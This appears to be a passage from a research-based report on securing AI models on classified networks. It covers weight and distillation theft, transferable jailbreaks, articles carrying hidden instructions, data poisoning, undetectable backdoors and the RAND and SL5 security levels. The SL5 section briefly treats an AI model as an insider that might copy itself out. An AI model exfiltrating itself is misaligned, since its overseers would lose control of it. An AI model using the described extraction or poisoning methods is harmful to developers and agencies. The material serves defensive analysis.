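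*Perry* also reports experiments on leaked network layouts. On a 50-machine network, one arrangement of decoys delayed a scripted attacker by 49% if it had to explore, but by only 2.5% if it already knew the layout. The informed attacker did not touch a decoy until it had taken all the data. On another test network, the defenders leaked a false layout, which slowed the same kind of attacker by about 55%. Defenders can therefore sometimes exploit an attacker's trust in stolen plans, provided the attacker does not also have the correct ones.

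### How far the results apply to classified networks

These experiments begin after the attacker has reached the system, so they don't test how well an air gap keeps attackers out. The Tularosa participants were professionals, but they averaged only about four years' experience of breaking into networks and rated their own skill near the middle of a five-point scale. They also risked nothing by setting off an alarm. A spy who fears exposure would probably be more careful, and might set off fewer alerts but also progress more slowly.

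The researchers built the Tularosa network for the study, and it lacked the clutter and mistakes of a real one. They suspect that bluffing might work better on a messier network, where attackers would have more oddities to misread as traps. Their decoys were also simple, and more convincing ones might have delayed attackers for longer.

None of the experiments included an insider. A system administrator may know which machines are decoys, and an analyst who copies documents their job allows them to read does not need to explore the network. Fake documents might catch an employee who browses outside their own work, as Jack Teixeira did.

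None of the attackers had much time, either. More than half of the Tularosa participants said their usual assignments lasted a week or longer, and the AI agents in Roh and colleagues' experiment had less than half an hour for each application. A foreign service with years to spend could watch which machines staff use and avoid the rest. The owner could respond by moving the decoys and making them look busy, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test whether that would work.

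## Experiments on AI models: what hiding a model does and does not protect

The owner of an AI model can hide its weights, its architecture (the size and arrangement of its layers), its training data, and its defences, such as the filters that block harmful requests. Nobody has publicly reconstructed the full weights of a large commercial model from its answers, but outsiders have learned or copied much else, and some attacks work without any of this hidden information.

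### Recovering part of a hidden model

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and architecture, citing competition and safety. A year later, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out this kind of information about other OpenAI models through the interface that paying customers use (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). For under $20, they recovered the entire last layer of two older models, ada and babbage.

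A language model's last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The scores can vary in only as many independent ways as there are internal numbers. By collecting enough answers, the researchers could count those ways and learn the model's width, a rough guide to its size. From the same answers, they could calculate the layer's weights, apart from a mathematical transformation that they could not determine.

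The researchers also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked them not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the whole last layer of these models would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but did not do it.

The architecture was therefore much harder to keep secret than the weights. Carlini and colleagues took only the last layer, a small part of the model, and saw no obvious way to go further and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. Their attack also depended on optional features that let customers adjust the scores and see probabilities. OpenAI and Google restricted these features after the researchers warned them, and an agency could switch them off. Another team independently found the same weakness at about the same time, so keeping quiet about it would probably not have protected the companies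 for long.

Training data can leak through answers too. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent about $200 on questions to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised word for word. For a model trained on classified documents, leaking this data is more serious than revealing a layer. Cleared users could still ask such questions on a closed network, though outsiders could not.

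### Copying a model's abilities

An attacker can copy a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories. Alibaba's was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. DeepSeek's count was about 150,000 in the first report and 12.1 million for just two weeks of July in the second.

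Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips, so it has reasons to stress the problem. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September. They named six companies and put the total at billions of tokens taken from several American developers since late 2024.

Anthropic tested how much hiding a model's reasoning hinders copying. It trained one copy on the full reasoning that Claude Opus 4.8 writes out before it answers, and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and the second scored 71.8%, as 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Hiding the full reasoning therefore lowered the copy's score by about nine percentage points, but the summaries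 were still enough to train a capable coding model.

Developers now hide a model's full reasoning from customers, but people who want to copy the model still try to extract it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a weeks-long effort in which operators manipulated conversations until the model reproduced reasoning it was supposed to withhold. They did this without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

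Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new defences cut the data copiers harvest by 90 to 99%. In a campaign the size of Alibaba's, an evenly applied cut of 90% would still leave about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three laboratories in the first report had combined, while a cut of 99% would leave about 1.5 million.

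Hiding the reasoning also has a downside for honest customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the reasoning is often the first place a user can see an automated process going wrong, so without it a bad process may run longer before anyone stops it. This is the familiar objection that obscurity keeps out people who would have noticed a problem. The case for hiding the reasoning is weaker on a classified network, because few users are likely to be copying the model and all of them need to catch its mistakes. An agency could reasonably ask its supplier to turn the restriction off.

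### Why a closed network is hard to copy from

The quality of a copy depends partly on how many answers the copier can collect, according to an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A spy with an ordinary account on a classified network who asked 100 questions every working day would have about 25,000 exchanges after a year. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign collected that many in 12 minutes. A spy who automated the questions could collect more, but their activity would look very different from that of the other analysts.

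Anthropic's experience supports the same conclusion. By September, all the copying campaigns it had detected were aimed at models on general sale, and it had seen no attempts to copy its restricted Mythos models. According to the advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of the models on general sale. This comparison is not an experiment, since Mythos customers differ from the public in many ways and Anthropic can report only the attempts it noticed. But the pattern is what one would expect if copiers need thousands of disposable accounts.

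A closed network has no outside connection, so it also prevents a supplier from passing its customers' requests to another company. The same investigation uncovered this kind of leak by accident. Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly sending some of their customers' requests to Claude and keeping the answers. The requests that Anthropic received from DeepSeek included working passwords for a Russian government database, sent by someone who was handling data for an agency linked to the defence ministry and had no way of knowing that an American company would see them.

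Closing the network leaves two gaps. First, if the network logs every exchange, someone who steals the log gets months of answers at once, along with the analysts' questions, so the log needs nearly as much protection as the model. Second, when the classified model is a version of a commercial product, a foreign laboratory can copy most of its abilities from the public version, so the closed network protects only what the agency added.

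### Attacks prepared on a different model

Someone who wants to mislead a model, rather than copy it, can often develop the attack using a different model. Researchers found in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it, and that a second classifier often mislabeled the same altered picture. This is probably because models trained for the same task on similar data rely on similar patterns. An input that exploits one of these patterns can work on any model that uses it.

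In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by companies, without access to the classifiers' weights, architecture or training data. They trained a stand-in for each classifier on labels they got by querying it, then altered pictures until the stand-in got them wrong. The altered pictures also fooled MetaMind's classifier 84% of the time, Google's 89% and Amazon's 96%.

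Results with language models have been much less even. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used small open models to create strings of text that got those models to answer harmful requests. The same strings worked on Google's PaLM 2 about 66% of the time but on Anthropic's Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Hidden weights hardly protected PaLM 2, and it is not clear how much of Claude 2's resistance came from secrecy.

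Search systems may have the same weakness. In *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024), researchers report training cheap, accurate copies of the models that OpenAI and Cohere sell for finding relevant documents. They suggest that an attacker could use such a copy to write passages that the original ranks too highly, but they did not measure this. For an intelligence agency, the risk would be a planted article that keeps appearing at the top of analysts' results.

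This matters for a classified network because an attacker doesn't need access to it. Suppose an agency runs a commercial model on the network and feeds it foreign news reports. A hostile intelligence service can buy access to the public version, test articles containing hidden instructions until one works, then publish that article where the agency will collect it. The agency's staff then carry it across the air gap. Any changes the agency has made to its copy of the model may make the attack fail, and this is one of the few cases where keeping those changes secret helps.

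### Defences tested by attackers who adapt

After 2013, researchers proposed many defences against altered pictures. Some worked by hiding the gradient, which measures how each small change to the input would affect the model's answer. Attackers use the gradient to choose which pixels to change. Without it, their usual methods fail, so the defence looks strong.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine of these defences, all newly accepted at a leading conference, and found that seven depended on hidden gradients. By estimating the gradients in other ways, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. The defences had left the models' mistakes in place and only made them harder to find with standard tools. This is probably the closest AI research has come to a direct test of security through obscurity, although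 the study covers image classifiers and not the systems that governments now buy.

Newer defences have had similar problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the attacks were adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of known attacks, so they measured how well each defence handled attackers who did not know about it.

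Defences can withstand such attacks better when they do not depend on surprise. In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by filters whose general method it had published. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them using the same technique on every level. The filters were beaten, but it took thousands of hours of combined effort, and the company could watch the attempts and respond.

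The copying campaigns of 2026 tested defences against real attackers. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. Anthropic blocked the vast majority, but the laboratory based a larger attack on the few that worked. The developers then improved their defences. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei.

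At a success rate of 0.2%, an attacker who could make 12,000 attempts would expect about 24 successes. The real rate may be higher for an attacker who studies the new defence, if the test relied on methods that worked against the old one. A classified network limits the number of attempts, because an insider who tried thousands of tricks on a monitored system should be easy to catch. But an outsider can make all those attempts on the commercial version and smuggle in only the one that works.

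### Poisoned training data

An agency also has to worry about what happened to a model before the agency received it. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public internet, which anyone can add to. Researchers had assumed that to poison a model, an attacker would need to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would make poisoning harder as training sets grew.

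In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as models get larger. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data, meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase.

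The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. If the average document in that data had 1,000 tokens, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. The reviewer would have to read about 720,000 documents to have a 50% chance.

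Souly and colleagues tested a simple and fairly harmless backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure during training. A backdoor that quietly changed an intelligence summary might need more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and their developers filter the data. The number of documents needed showed no upward trend across a 20-fold range of model sizes, which is a good reason not to rely on size for protection. But nobody has shown that 250 web pages could corrupt the kind of model governments are now installing.

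### Backdoors that testers may never find

Testing a finished model for a backdoor is hard because the testers do not know the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that detecting one is practically impossible in some cases where a dishonest supplier trains a model for a client.

In the most general construction, the backdoor is triggered only by inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which only the supplier can produce. A tester can query the clean and backdoored models as often as they like, but finding an input on which the two differ would be as hard as forging a signature. The backdoor follows Kerckhoffs's principle because the supplier's secret is a key, so a client who knows exactly how such backdoors work still cannot trigger this one.

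That result covers testers who can only ask questions. For certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that even a client who has all the weights and the training data cannot tell in any practical amount of time whether the backdoor is there. This proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard, as most modern encryption does. It does not cover large language models trained in the usual way, and the attacker is the supplier, not a stranger who plants web pages. The proof rules out a general guarantee that testing will find every backdoor, but tests may still find many of them.

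Some recent tests can detect backdoors in AI models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the poisoned training data. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks which of them cause the unusual internal activity associated with a trigger. It recovered working triggers from a range of models without being told what to look for. It works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, and it needs the model's weights. An agency that has the weights can run such a scan itself, but if the supplier keeps them secret to prevent theft, the agency has to rely on the supplier's assurances.

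Screening the data before training would avoid some of this trouble. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) would require it in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but they call reliable detection of such material an open research problem.

### Flaws that come in with the model

When an agency copies a model trained on public data onto a classified network, it copies the model's flaws too. Millions of people use the public version, and some of them notice odd behaviour and report it. The classified copy may have only a few thousand users, who cannot discuss their work with outside experts. Even if the agency keeps its copy up to date, public reports would not help it find a backdoor trigger chosen to appear only in secret work, such as the codename of an operation or the standard heading of an intelligence report, because no member of the public would ever type it.

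Secrecy gives some protection against such a trigger, because an attacker who does not know the codename or the heading cannot choose it. They would have to use something predictable, such as the name of a shipyard, or plant the trigger in a document that the agency collects. However, headings and codenames tend to stay in use for years, and many people know them. An agency can also limit the damage from an undiscovered backdoor, for instance by comparing the model's summaries with those of an unrelated model, which is unlikely to have the same backdoor.

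The small experiments apply most directly when an agency trains a model further on its own documents. Souly and colleagues tested this stage too, on an open model with 8 billion parameters and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial product. They planted examples that taught the models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, while the models behaved normally without it. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. An agency's own training set could easily be that small. It might also include intercepted messages and captured files written by adversaries who may have expected the agency to read them.

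## Expert assessments of what would keep AI models safe from state attackers

An attacker who copies a model's weights does not need to imitate the model by studying its answers. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND asked specialists what it would take to stop such a theft and used their responses to create a scale from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). Later proposals for defending AI against foreign governments build on this scale.

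RAND's researchers considered only theft and left out data poisoning and sabotage, so their levels measure confidentiality, not integrity or availability. A model could have SL5 protection and still contain a backdoor planted before the model arrived.

### Five grades of attacker and five levels of protection

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, six were government security specialists, six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialised in insider threats. With their help, the researchers divided attackers into five grades by the size of the operation each could mount:

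| Grade | People | Time | Budget (up to) | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal gangs, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists with state backing | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agencies on standard operations |
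| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states on their top priorities |

Each security level is the protection that would probably stop an attacker of the same grade, but SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would stop most grade 5 operations.

The researchers then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Most had real precedents. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each one was for each grade of attacker, and the researchers tabulated a rough average. Eight were probably infeasible for the three weaker grades but feasible for attackers with state backing, so a company used to defending itself against criminals might never have considered them.

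These scores estimate how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security, plus any particular defence the attack is aimed at. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker one step closer to the weights. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a classified network would probably lose its model. A low score isn't very reassuring either if the attacker can keep trying, since an attacker who runs ten independent operations, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

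RAND judged that crossing an air gap is harder than attacking a connected system but has significant precedent. Many Secret and Top Secret networks run automatic tests for whether anything on them can reach the internet. One expert said that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year on such networks. It is unclear whether this figure is for each network or for a group of them. An accidental connection is not a theft, but the figure suggests that an air gap needs constant checking.

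An attacker can also try to create a connection. They could sabotage an important service and hope that staff hurrying to repair it will plug in outside equipment. They could also use a side channel, such as the faint radio signals, sounds or power fluctuations that computers give off. Many experts thought a side channel far too slow to leak a whole model, but it could leak the key that decrypts one, because a 256-bit key is about 30 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights.

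The experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a grade 5 operation. An average of such different opinions is not very informative. Most of the experts also commented on fewer than half of the routes, so some scores may depend on a few people.

Expert judgement is still useful where public evidence is weakest. Many of the national security specialists said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. They could therefore identify attack routes that a count of publicly known breaches would miss, although outsiders cannot check their claims. This makes the list of routes more trustworthy than the scores, but neither gives the probability that a particular network is secure.

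RAND's requirements for SL5 include protection equivalent to that for compartmented Top Secret information. There are many other requirements, including eight independent layers of security, formal checks of key hardware and an active search for unknown flaws, so a Top Secret classification is not enough to place a network at SL5. In 2024 the researchers thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

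### The draft SL5 standard

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier, published version 0.1 of a standard for reaching SL5, the top security level. To write it, Thiergart and colleagues drew on security staff from AI companies, former officials and data centre operators. They concentrated on measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips, because they want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

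The draft assumes a grade 5 attacker, equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It focuses mainly on a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, since a rival state would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage that AI. Unlike RAND's 2024 study, the draft covers integrity and availability as well as theft. It also treats the AI model as a possible insider that might try to copy itself out, but leaves measures specific to that danger for later versions.

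The outer defence is an air-gapped network on which the company develops, trains and uses its models. The network may include several sites joined by encrypted links. Each link must use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

Inside this network, the weights sit in smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, each within a single facility. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Researchers can experiment more freely on the rest of the network, where a mistake does not give a program direct access to the weights.

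A weight enclave still has to send out answers, so Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that limits how much data can leave, even if an attacker has taken over every computer inside undetected. They leave the limit to each company. At a million bits per second, for example, a terabyte (8 trillion bits) would take about 93 days to send. The same link could carry 2.7 billion tokens of answers a day, at roughly four bytes per token of text.

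| Limit on outgoing data | Text it could carry per day | Time to leak 1 TB using the whole link | Time using 1% of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion bits per second | 2.7 trillion tokens | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| 1 million bits per second | 2.7 billion tokens | 93 days | 25 years |
| 100,000 bits per second | 270 million tokens | 2.5 years | 250 years |

A thief who used the whole link would crowd out legitimate answers, and users would soon complain, so the last column is closer to what a careful thief could expect. However, compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut all the times in the table by three-quarters.

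This protection depends on the model being much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave. It does little against distillation, because the copier wants the model's answers, which have to leave. In a day or two, the middle link in the table could carry a few billion tokens, the scale of copying that US agencies reported. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a drive. The draft requires encrypted drives for legitimate transfers too big for the link, so people with authorised access will sometimes be carrying whole models.

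RAND's experts had argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both groups could be right about different uses. A model that answers analysts' questions in text needs little bandwidth, but training one model across several sites means moving huge amounts of data between them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their limit may make such training infeasible.

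To deal with insiders, they sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, two of them must be present at all times, and two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights. If one employee in 500 were disloyal, the chance that two randomly chosen employees were both disloyal would be one in 250,000. But a spy will not choose a partner at random, and at least two Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos at the same time. The second person must also understand what the first is doing, which many of Microsoft's digital escorts did not.

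Under the draft, companies must also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, inspect critical hardware for tampering and examine their suppliers' suppliers. Outside data goes first to a physically separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoned examples and hidden instructions, as far as current methods allow, and people review what the software flags. Companies record which version of the software checked each item so that they can screen old data again when detection improves.

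### What the draft borrows from classified systems

Much of this is familiar from classified work. The buildings follow the rules for SCIFs (the guarded rooms used for compartmented intelligence), including shielding against side channels. Employees fill in a private version of the government's security clearance form. The complete standard will build on Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud requirements for Secret information.

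In several places the draft is stricter than the rules for classified networks. SCIF rules require physically protected cables only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires them even for encrypted traffic leaving a weight enclave's protected area. It also requires AI chips to keep their contents secret from the computers that control them, which current commercial chips do only in part. Its limits on outgoing data and screening for poisoned examples address dangers that the designers of older classified networks had little reason to consider. An agency that installs a model on such a network would have to add these measures, because the network's existing approval doesn't mean they are in place.

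In other respects, governments are better placed to protect their systems. Companies cannot investigate their employees as thoroughly as a state can, and they usually cannot buy the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for classified traffic. The draft also lets a company's own security officer certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

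The draft also leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough, whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, and whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Its openness about these gaps makes it easier to trust as a list of problems. However, it is weak evidence of security because it describes a design and contains no results from attacks on a working version.

### A data centre that only answers questions

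A finished model is easier to protect than one that researchers are still changing. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that only run trained models, a task called inference. RAND now says that developers can build such a facility with proven technology. The new design gives up most of the flexibility that made SL5 so difficult, so this does not directly contradict RAND's 2024 judgement.

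The design divides the data centre into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to travel in only one direction. A common kind has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, so it cannot send a signal back. An attacker who takes over the receiving side of a diode cannot use it to send requests to the sending side. But the model's answers still have to leave the data centre, and an outward diode can carry stolen data as easily as legitimate answers, so it also needs a limit on volume and a check on content.

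RAND would use formal verification for the most critical components, which means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires for every possible input. Ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone tried. Formal verification works best on small, simple components, which is one reason the designers removed every feature they could. The proof can't cover an attack that the specification leaves out, such as bribing a technician. Proving that data can cross a boundary only in the permitted way also doesn't show whether the model's answers are honest.

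The operating constraints are considerable. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes one such design, with intermittent service that tolerates delays, fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tightly controlled deliveries and very few people on site. Comer and Young found that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre had "limited upside". An agency could accept these constraints for a model that analyses a batch of satellite images overnight, but much less easily for an assistant that thousands of analysts use all day, or for AI agents that need to connect to other systems.

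Fixed software is also slow to repair. To fix a flaw or install a better version of the model, the operators have to repeat the whole approval process. The design relies on a small, verified system having few flaws, most of them out of attackers' reach. That is reasonable for a national security model with a narrow job, and RAND recommends the design mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The system has not yet been designed in detail or prototyped, so nobody knows what a red team would find.

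### Ideas small enough to remember

Limits on outgoing data protect weights because weights are huge, but they would do little to protect an idea for training a better model. Such an idea may fit on one page, which would cross even the slowest link in the table in about a quarter of a second, and an employee could also remember it.

In July, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, improvements of this kind halved the computing power language models needed for a given performance about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. A stolen insight may improve every model a rival trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give it only one model. The rival needs enough computing power and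 skilled staff to use the insight, and some insights are worth stealing for only a few weeks before others discover them.

The 20 experts who took part worried most about people. Employees might reveal something by accident at a conference or a party, and former employees take their knowledge to their next job. Several of the 44 attack routes were feasible even for the weakest attackers, because those routes depended on defenders' mistakes rather than technical skill. The researchers also added routes that matter little for model weights, such as reading a screen over somebody's shoulder.

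The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments, so that one disloyal or careless person can reveal only part of it. At the second level, this means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The fourth level adds cryptographic barriers between compartments and false information planted to identify leakers. At the fifth level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff cannot work on this research remotely, face travel restrictions and may have to live on site. Staff at Los Alamos lived under similar restrictions, but Klaus Fuchs still passed on the bomb's design.

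Compartments also make research harder, because many advances come from combining ideas. The experts mostly agreed that the strictest measures would improve security and seriously disrupt work, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption. Some experts with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted the value of soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not settle either dispute, and a company's answer would depend on how long it needs to keep the secret.

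When a government runs a commercial model on a classified network, most of the insights behind the model are outside that network, in the heads and files of the supplier's staff. An agency that trains its own models has more control over those insights, but it would need researchers willing to work under these conditions.

### Whether governments should secure AI development themselves

If companies cannot reach SL5 on their own, one answer is to move the development of the most advanced AI under government security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*, saying that AI companies were protecting their secrets badly and that only the government had the infrastructure and expertise to protect something so important. A state can do far more than a company can to investigate people before trusting them, prosecute those who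 leak, and use spies to learn what foreign services are planning.

Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government, also judged existing security inadequate, concluding that neither AI laboratories nor data centres could stop a state from stealing model weights. TIME covered their study in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. They also warned that China makes most of the generators, transformers and other critical components that data centres need, and could delay replacements after an attack. Government guards would not prevent such delays, because a government project would need the same parts.

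Many people who want the state to do more stop short of calling for a government project. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. The top priority was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Partnerships between government and companies came sixth. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and governments and could profit from some of the recommendations. However, only a government can provide the deterrence that ranked first.

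Official work is moving in a similar direction. NIST's July draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), offers basic recommendations for companies' data centres. It responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI facilities, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that officials require incident reports from operators and map their supply chains. These proposals would leave the companies in charge of their own models.

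Some opponents of a government AI project expect foreign spies to get in regardless. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American "Manhattan Project" for AI would provoke rivals to spy on it and sabotage it. Espionage at the original Manhattan Project supports their view, as does the later loss of secrets at the CIA and NSA. The experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers would presumably agree.

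Past leaks show that government security sometimes fails, but not that it is no better than a company's. Even delaying a theft could be valuable when an insight may be out of date within a year. A single project might also reduce the overall risk even if it is a more attractive target. Suppose that four companies each have a 30% chance of losing a leading model in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses its model is 76%, so a single government project with a 50% chance of losing its model would be less risky. The project would be riskier if the companies shared so many suppliers and methods that they tended to fail together, or if it attracted attacks that none of them would have faced.

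Another objection is that secrecy would keep out people who might notice that the AI itself was dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that training the most advanced AI in secret would be unsafe because too few experts could examine the developer's reasoning, and that it would give too much power to whoever controlled the AI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought raised similar concerns about power when they considered merging Western AI projects into one. They thought the effect on security was unclear and that the merger would probably do more harm than good.

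This objection applies most strongly to hiding everything. A developer can keep the weights and training methods secret and still publish its safety tests, or let selected outsiders examine the model under supervision. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) includes a matrix for weighing kinds of outside access against their risks. A government project could also invite independent experts, as officials did for Skipjack, although someone outside that review found the way around Clipper's police access.

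## AI already running on classified networks

US agencies were installing commercial AI models on classified networks while specialists were still drafting a standard for SL5. Most of these models count as classified AI only because they run on a classified system.

### Which models run where

In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated Top Secret cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files that analysts gave it but did not learn from them.

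Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks later that year through a deal with two contractors, as German (2026) explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Palantir supplied the software and Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplied the cloud, at Impact Level 6, which is for Secret information. Claude also became part of Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and finding targets.

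In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out using its model for mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified use on 28 February.

On 1 May the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their AI on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* covers Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Impact Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

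The eight companies in the announcement may not all have products running yet. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies had contracts while others were still settling the details, and the Pentagon gave no start dates. OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, had already deployed tools for military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

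In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Maven had switched months earlier and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok.

| Supplier | Known role on US classified networks | Publicly known dates |
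|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, with OpenAI's GPT-4 | Isolated Top Secret cloud for intelligence agencies | Announced May 2024 |
| Anthropic | Claude in Palantir's software, hosted by AWS | Deal in 2024; due to leave Pentagon systems by the end of September 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT in Maven; approved for Impact Levels 6 and 7 | Agreement in February 2026; in Maven by September |
| SpaceX | Grok in Maven; approved for both levels | In Maven by September 2026 |
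| Google, Reflection and NVIDIA | Approved for both levels | Agreements announced May 2026; no start dates |
| Microsoft, AWS and Oracle | Approved for both levels, mainly as cloud providers | Agreements announced May 2026; no start dates |

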